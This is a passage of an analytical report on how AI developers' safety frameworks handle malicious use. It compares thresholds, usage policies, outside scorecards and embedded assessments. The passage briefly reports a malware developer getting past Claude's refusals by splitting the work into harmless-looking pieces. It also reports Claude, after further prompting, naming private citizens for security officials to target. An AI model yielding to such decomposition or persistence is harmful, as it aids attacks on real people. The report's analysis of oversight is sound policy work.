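This gap probably affects some harms more than others. Someone who wants help with a difficult attack has a reason to risk using the best commercial model, but a scammer who needs only convincing messages can get them from a much weaker model that nobody monitors. Developers' records may therefore understate simple, common crimes the most, and the frameworks also leave these crimes out.

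### Common harms without thresholds

The three frameworks set no thresholds for surveillance, fraud or sexual images, although these harm many people. Their most detailed thresholds are for biological attacks, but none of Anthropic's cases is a mass-casualty attack or an attempt at one. Anthropic says its biological cases are not evidence that such an attack is imminent.

A critic could conclude that developers prioritize the wrong harms. The usual reply is that past counts of misuse are little help in estimating the risk of rare disasters, and that usage policies cover the other harms.

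The point about rare disasters is sound. Suppose that catastrophic attacks happen at random, at a steady average rate, and that none has happened in four years, roughly the time since ChatGPT came out. Even if the true rate were 0.75 attacks a year, the chance of seeing none in four years would be about 5%:

e^(−0.75 × 4) = e^(−3) ≈ 0.05

Four years without an attack rule out, at 95% confidence, only rates above three attacks every four years. Nobody thinks the rate is that high, so a drafter can learn almost nothing from the absence of attacks. The rate also hasn't been constant, because models have become far more capable during those years. Safeguards may also have prevented some attacks.

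However, the absence of a catastrophe so far can't justify a threshold without other evidence, because it is equally compatible with every disaster anyone can imagine. For biology, that evidence comes from expert assessments, tests of models and trials with people. A developer that proposed a threshold for another unprecedented catastrophe would need similar evidence.

The written usage policies of at least Anthropic and OpenAI do cover the rest, as claimed. They offer much weaker coverage in practice, because developers mostly enforce them after someone has begun to break them. By the time Anthropic banned the consultant in Mali, the software was already in use. The group in Yemen had built a simulation toolkit that works without Claude. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind the chikungunya platform, its operator was back within days.

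Enforcing usage rules also depends on the model and its filters recognising prohibited use. Claude refused nine of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but the safeguards were less consistent when the developer split the work into harmless-looking pieces. In another case, Claude refused to produce a report for Chinese security officials but, after further prompting, gave them guidance that named ten private citizens to target for "control".

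The best argument for adding capability thresholds is that, unlike usage policies, they can hold back a model's release. This argument applies better to some areas than to others.

Surveillance is a poor candidate for a capability threshold. The consultant in Mali needed programming skill, so any model that can write complex software would cross a threshold for building a surveillance system. Developers would then have to apply the strongest safeguards to every coding model, which wouldn't help anyone recognise the dangerous customers. Fraud is a poor candidate for the same reason, since any model that can hold a pleasant conversation can run a fake dating profile. For both harms, checking customers and monitoring whole accounts would probably do more good than a threshold.

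The case for a threshold is much stronger for cyberattacks, where testers can measure specialised skills and both OpenAI and Google already have thresholds. Anthropic's voluntary policy has none, and the company's own evidence makes that harder to defend than it was before the September report. Guidance software for weapons may also be specialised enough to test. Anthropic currently mentions weapons only as one example under its threshold for automated research. A model could give a small group useful help with a missile long before it met that threshold, which requires the ability to do or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams.

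Sexual images need a different kind of rule because even a modest image generator can produce them, so their danger doesn't grow gradually with a model's ability. A developer could require every image tool to pass a fixed test before release, whatever its other abilities.

### Where misuse has changed the rules

Anthropic's usage policy shows the clearest influence of real cases. When Anthropic added a section on attacks against computer systems in 2025, it cited risks described in its March 2025 threat report. In October 2026, Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced another revision, which the company said drew on misuse in influence operations, weapons development and surveillance over the past year.

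The revision brought the rules on fake accounts, fake news sites and hidden sponsors into one section. Anthropic says it already prohibited this conduct, but in rules scattered across several parts of the policy. So the cases mostly led Anthropic to describe the misuse more clearly, and changed little about what it forbids. The new section does, however, name the fairly recent tactic of planting misleading material in the sources that search engines and AI systems use for their answers.

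The rules Anthropic added on targeting, fire control and weapons on drones closely match the cases in the September report. Those cases include a Chinese project on fire control for anti-torpedo weapons, a suite of targeting software, and a Russian team's swarm of attack drones.

*Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the same revision also loosened one rule, ending a blanket ban on using Claude for personalised vote targeting. A month earlier, Anthropic had described the platform in Malaysia, which used census data and millions of voter records to target people by constituency and exploit divisions over race and religion. Other rules still forbid that platform's fake accounts and invented allegations. But a campaign that used the same kind of data for honest messages might now be acceptable, so detecting deception becomes more important.

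Anthropic has not changed its capability thresholds to reflect any of this. Its list of versions shows no revision of the Responsible Scaling Policy since July 8, two months before the threat report. The revisions earlier in 2026 changed the thresholds for novel weapons and automated research but added none for cyberattacks, surveillance or influence operations.

Conventional weapons have come closest to being treated as a listed harm. Alongside the September report, Anthropic introduced tests of how well models can locate people from fragments of information and engineer drones to hit moving targets. It found that models were steadily improving at such tasks, and it had recently launched classifiers to block work on weapons and powerful explosives. But its policy doesn't specify which test results would require stronger protection.

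## Judging a framework from outside

People outside an AI developer rarely see its full test results or hear how it decided to release a model, so they have to judge its safety framework mostly from the text and from what the developer discloses later. A sound framework lets them predict what the developer will do when a model becomes dangerous, and check afterwards whether it did. For example, if a developer promised to withhold a model until skilled testers had spent 2,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, outsiders could tell if it broke that promise. They couldn't do the same if it said only that it "may consider further safeguards as appropriate", because anything it did later would be consistent with that statement.

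### Scoring twelve frameworks on 65 criteria

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 weighted criteria. They work at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management. They took the criteria from an earlier proposal that adapts practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

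The criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total. Risk identification covers how a developer finds dangers and works out how they could cause harm. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the developer will accept and what measurable signs would show it had reached that limit. Risk treatment covers safeguards, security and monitoring. Risk governance covers who decides, who can object and who audits.

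Each criterion gets a score from 0% (absent) to 100% (exemplary). Firm promises score higher than statements about what a company "may" do. One researcher scored the first three dimensions, another scored governance, and two more reviewed all the results. The team published a reason for each of the 780 scores, so a developer that disagrees can point to the exact passage.

| Developer | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Identification | Analysis |
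|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% |
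| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% |
| Best score on every criterion combined | 54% | 75% | 54% | 47% | 39% |

The median score is 18%. Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational, because it holds a young field to standards that older industries took decades to develop. The last row is therefore a fairer comparison. It shows that a developer that copied the best existing text on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

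Governance has the most room for improvement of this kind. Banks and nuclear operators have long had risk officers and internal auditors, so developers have examples to follow. Yet eight of the twelve developers scored zero for an executive risk officer, and seven scored zero for internal audit. Risk analysis has the lowest ceiling, possibly because some of the methods it needs don't exist yet.

Small differences in the totals mean little. If all 65 criteria counted equally, raising one from 25% to 50% would add about 0.4 points, so three such changes would close the gap between Anthropic's and OpenAI's totals.

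### What the frameworks lacked on misuse

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind shared the best score for safeguards against misuse, at 40%. Amazon, which named specific encryption standards, had the best score for security against theft, at 74%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that people who protect AI models from misuse have few established methods to borrow, unlike security teams.

No developer scored above 10% for measurable safeguard targets, such as a rule that fewer than 1% of jailbreak attempts may succeed. None scored above 25% for showing that its safeguards were strong enough for the danger. Only OpenAI and G42 described a process for outsiders to verify safeguards against misuse, and both left it optional.

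The developers did even worse at looking for kinds of risk not already on their lists. Nine scored zero, and the other three scored 10% at most. This is a serious weakness for misuse in particular, because threat reports keep describing cases that don't fit the listed harms.

A developer can list a more ordinary harm, as Meta does by including widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud and scams among its catastrophic outcomes. The wave of small frauds that OpenAI's criteria would probably exclude is much more likely to count under Meta's wording.

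Two developers revised their frameworks during the study, and both weakened some of their promises on misuse. Google DeepMind had listed the evidence it would use to monitor models after release, including incidents of misuse, but the next version of its framework mentioned only "post-market monitoring". xAI dropped a commitment to have outside red teams test its safeguards. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes, though they acknowledge that a company can simplify its text without changing its practice.

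The study has important limits. A company can score well for promises it doesn't keep. xAI, for example, had committed to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card. The scores also reflect whether a company has a process rather than how good it is, so a company can still earn credit for a threshold set far too high. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this, and readers can check the reasons for G42's scores.

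Anthropic's 34% score is also out of date because it applies to version 2.2 of the company's policy. That version tied for the top score on commitments to stop development when safeguards fall short, but Anthropic has since dropped its unilateral promise to pause.

### What OpenAI requires and what it only allows

In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) examined only the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework. They asked whether each relevant passage demands, requests, encourages or merely allows an action. By their definition, people can work around a request but not a demand. They then compared the framework with 24 risk categories in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue drawn from research on AI.

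Three of the 24 categories concern malicious actors. OpenAI's framework calls for evaluations in only one of them, which covers cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, and even there it calls for none on lethal autonomous weapons or high-yield explosives. It allows, but does not call for, evaluations in the other two. One covers fraud and targeted manipulation, and the other covers large-scale disinformation, surveillance and influence.

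Coggins and colleagues also traced who could stop a dangerous release. OpenAI's chief executive, or a designee, appoints the Safety Advisory Group, decides its resources, can reject its advice and can act without it. A board committee can reverse these decisions. Coggins and colleagues doubt the committee's independence because, they say, the chief executive helps lead it. But they cite a 2024 announcement, which may not describe the committee that oversaw the 2025 framework.

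The researchers' main finding, that OpenAI's framework demands nothing, is less informative than it sounds. They reason partly that the framework is "nothing more than a PDF file". That is true of every voluntary policy, so it can't separate a strong framework from a weak one. They also say that OpenAI "encourages" the release of models with medium capability for severe harm, because it removed the low and medium levels from its framework. "Allows" would be more accurate. The distinction between what OpenAI requests and what it only allows is much more useful, because it shows which kinds of misuse the company could stop testing for without departing from its framework.

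California's SB 53 has since given some frameworks legal force. According to Stelling and colleagues, a developer can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. OpenAI's official document under that law is the Frontier Governance Framework, not the one Coggins and colleagues studied. Under this framework, OpenAI applies its risk processes to models it has released. It applies them to internal models only in some cases, for risks from circumventing oversight.

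### Counting elements and giving grades

METR's December 2025 comparison was simpler, recording which of nine common elements each of the twelve frameworks contained without scoring them. All twelve described safeguards for released models, some form of oversight and a plan for updates. Nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight did so for halting development. Only seven included a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities during testing, so tests under the other five could underestimate what a determined attacker would get from the model.

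METR also listed the threats each framework covers. Eleven of the twelve cover biological weapons, while only Google DeepMind's and NVIDIA's cover persuasion or manipulation. The comparison is useful for learning what is normal in the industry, but the presence of an element is weak evidence of its strength. METR counts all twelve developers as having safeguards against misuse, but Stelling and colleagues scored none of them above 40% for those safeguards.

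The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers companies' practices as well as their written frameworks. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies from public material and a survey until June 3, 2026. It organised the evidence into 37 indicators in six domains. Seven experts then graded each company in each domain, and the institute averaged their grades.

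| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D- |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | C- |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

Reviewers rated Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud above Meta on current harms, although Meta has published a framework and they have not. In the reviewers' judgment, then, a published framework does not guarantee good practice.

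The index has no separate grade for malicious use. The relevant evidence is spread across indicators such as human uplift trials, dangerous-capability tests, protection against attempts to train safeguards away, and military use. The domain on current harms also covers user privacy and watermarking, so a company could improve its grade there without doing anything to prevent malicious use.

Readers also can't see how much the reviewers disagreed. Each reviewer chose how much weight to give the evidence, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential. A grade of C could mean that all seven reviewers roughly agreed, or that some gave an A and others failed the company. One of the 37 indicators also rewards companies for taking part in the institute's own survey.

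### Why the judges disagree

Two reviews can rank the same companies differently and both be right if one scores what the companies have written and the other scores what they do. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, 21% to 20%, because Meta was more explicit about threat scenarios and monitoring while Google used more optional wording. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers, who also considered testing, research and incidents, put Google ahead.

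OpenAI's threat reports are another example. The institute counts them in OpenAI's favour, but Stelling and colleagues leave them out because they are not part of OpenAI's framework. This is a large omission for a reader interested in malicious use, since the reports are some of the best public evidence that a developer enforces its rules.

No outside assessment measures how much misuse a framework prevented, which is the outcome that matters most. The index comes closest with its indicator for major incidents. But a company may have few known incidents because it has few users or doesn't look for misuse, and nobody can count the attacks that safeguards discouraged.

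The evaluators do agree on some points. Coggins and colleagues object to OpenAI's leadership being able to overrule its safety advisers, and the institute recommends removing that power. Like Stelling and colleagues, the institute also wants thresholds that outsiders can measure. This agreement matters more than the exact rankings, but it isn't fully independent, since the institute's four indicators for frameworks have the same names as Stelling and colleagues' four dimensions.

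### The case for flexibility and secrecy

Developers argue that they can't responsibly fix every detail in advance. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be necessary. Stelling and colleagues also report the Frontier Model Forum's argument that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors continue to use weaker safeguards.

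Publishing some details, such as every successful attack on a developer's classifiers, would also help attackers. Anthropic's policy allows it to remove material from its public risk reports to protect public safety, trade secrets or personal privacy, or to comply with the law. Anthropic promises to disclose that each redaction exists and aims to give a brief reason.

Stelling and colleagues accept that flexible wording suits a document meant to help a company learn. But they argue that legislators increasingly treat frameworks as a way to hold companies to account, and outsiders can't check a promise that leaves every important decision open. They also note that a company can change its mind openly, as Anthropic did when it explained at length why it had dropped its pause commitment.

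The argument for secrecy justifies withholding methods from the public, but not targets, because a criminal learns almost nothing useful from a rule that no more than 1% of attacks may succeed. It also does not justify withholding methods from vetted auditors who are bound to confidentiality. Scientific uncertainty is a good reason to leave a biological threshold somewhat vague, but not to be vague about who may overrule the chief executive or whether an auditor may publish unfavorable findings.

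### Who gets to look inside

None of the twelve developers that Stelling and colleagues studied had promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post before publication. METR disclosed these conditions, but readers can't know whether it would have written something different without them.

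Anthropic's policy gives outside reviewers more freedom. They can publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about Anthropic's conduct. The reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its reviewers can't have close personal relationships with Anthropic's staff. The Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice of reviewer. Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days and withholds only what it must to comply with the law or protect its legal rights.

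However, this review is compulsory only if the Trust asks for one or if a heavily redacted report covers a model that can automate AI research. A model could therefore pose a serious risk of misuse, such as by crossing the threshold for novel biological weapons, without triggering a review. When a compulsory review takes place, at least one reviewer must see every section, including those on weapons.

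OpenAI has begun to let assessors work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated November 16, 2026, names four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a six-person team that will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert human control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a planned six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will study what happens inside the models.

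Apollo Research has better publication terms than METR had in June. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo Research as saying that OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but may not request removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research can establish the same facts independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo Research can say so.

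Critics say the programme falls short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for these assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

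Almost none of this work concerns malicious use. OpenAI says the first assessments focus on "alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use". By its own account, it deals with misuse later, when it releases a model to customers. Other recent projects have a similar focus. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the risk of misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends starting with the monitoring of internal agents, their security controls and model alignment.

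This emphasis is understandable after the Hugging Face breach, and independent groups such as the UK AI Security Institute already test safeguards against misuse. But those groups mostly attack a model from the outside, so they can't easily see whether staff review flagged accounts promptly or whether the filters cover every way of accessing the model. An embedded assessor who could inspect those systems might have found the gap on Anthropic's contractor platforms long before the company did.

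Assessors of misuse would need a rule on when to publish, because a report on an unrepaired weakness could help attackers. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication. A set deadline would stop a company from citing repairs to delay publication indefinitely.

Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). If auditors only compare a company's conduct with its own framework, they will examine misuse only as far as the framework covers it, and a company that made vague promises would pass easily.

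### Six questions for any framework

A reader who wants to judge how well a framework deals with malicious use can ask:

1. Which harmful uses does it cover, and why does it leave out the others?
2. Could an outsider tell when a model has crossed a threshold?
3. What must the developer then do, and what may it choose to do?
4. How well do the safeguards have to work?
5. Who can overrule the managers who want to release the model?
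6. Who checks the developer's claims, and how would the public learn of a failure?

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons but none for cyberattacks, and it doesn't explain that omission. It does require each risk report to state how Anthropic chose the threats it assesses, so those reports are the next place to look for an explanation. An outsider would struggle to tell when a model had crossed either weapons threshold, because applying them as worded requires so much judgement.

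Anthropic's firmest promise on misuse is to maintain or improve its current protections against known chemical and biological weapons. But it can depart from the specific safeguards described in a risk report if it tracks and reports noteworthy changes. Its minimum standard for classifiers is the closest thing it has to a limit on how often attacks may succeed.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the final decision. Whether the board and the Trust must approve it depends on how much it relies on a comparison with competitors, so a high rating for the risk of misuse would not by itself require their approval.

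The policy is strongest on disclosure. Anthropic must report noteworthy departures from its safeguards and record every change to the policy. Staff can report violations anonymously, and Anthropic promises not to use contracts to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. About once a year, it commissions a third-party review of whether it followed its procedures, but the review doesn't cover whether the results were good. Outside testers may look for ways past the classifiers, but the policy doesn't clearly make anyone outside Anthropic responsible for checking that the classifiers are switched on.
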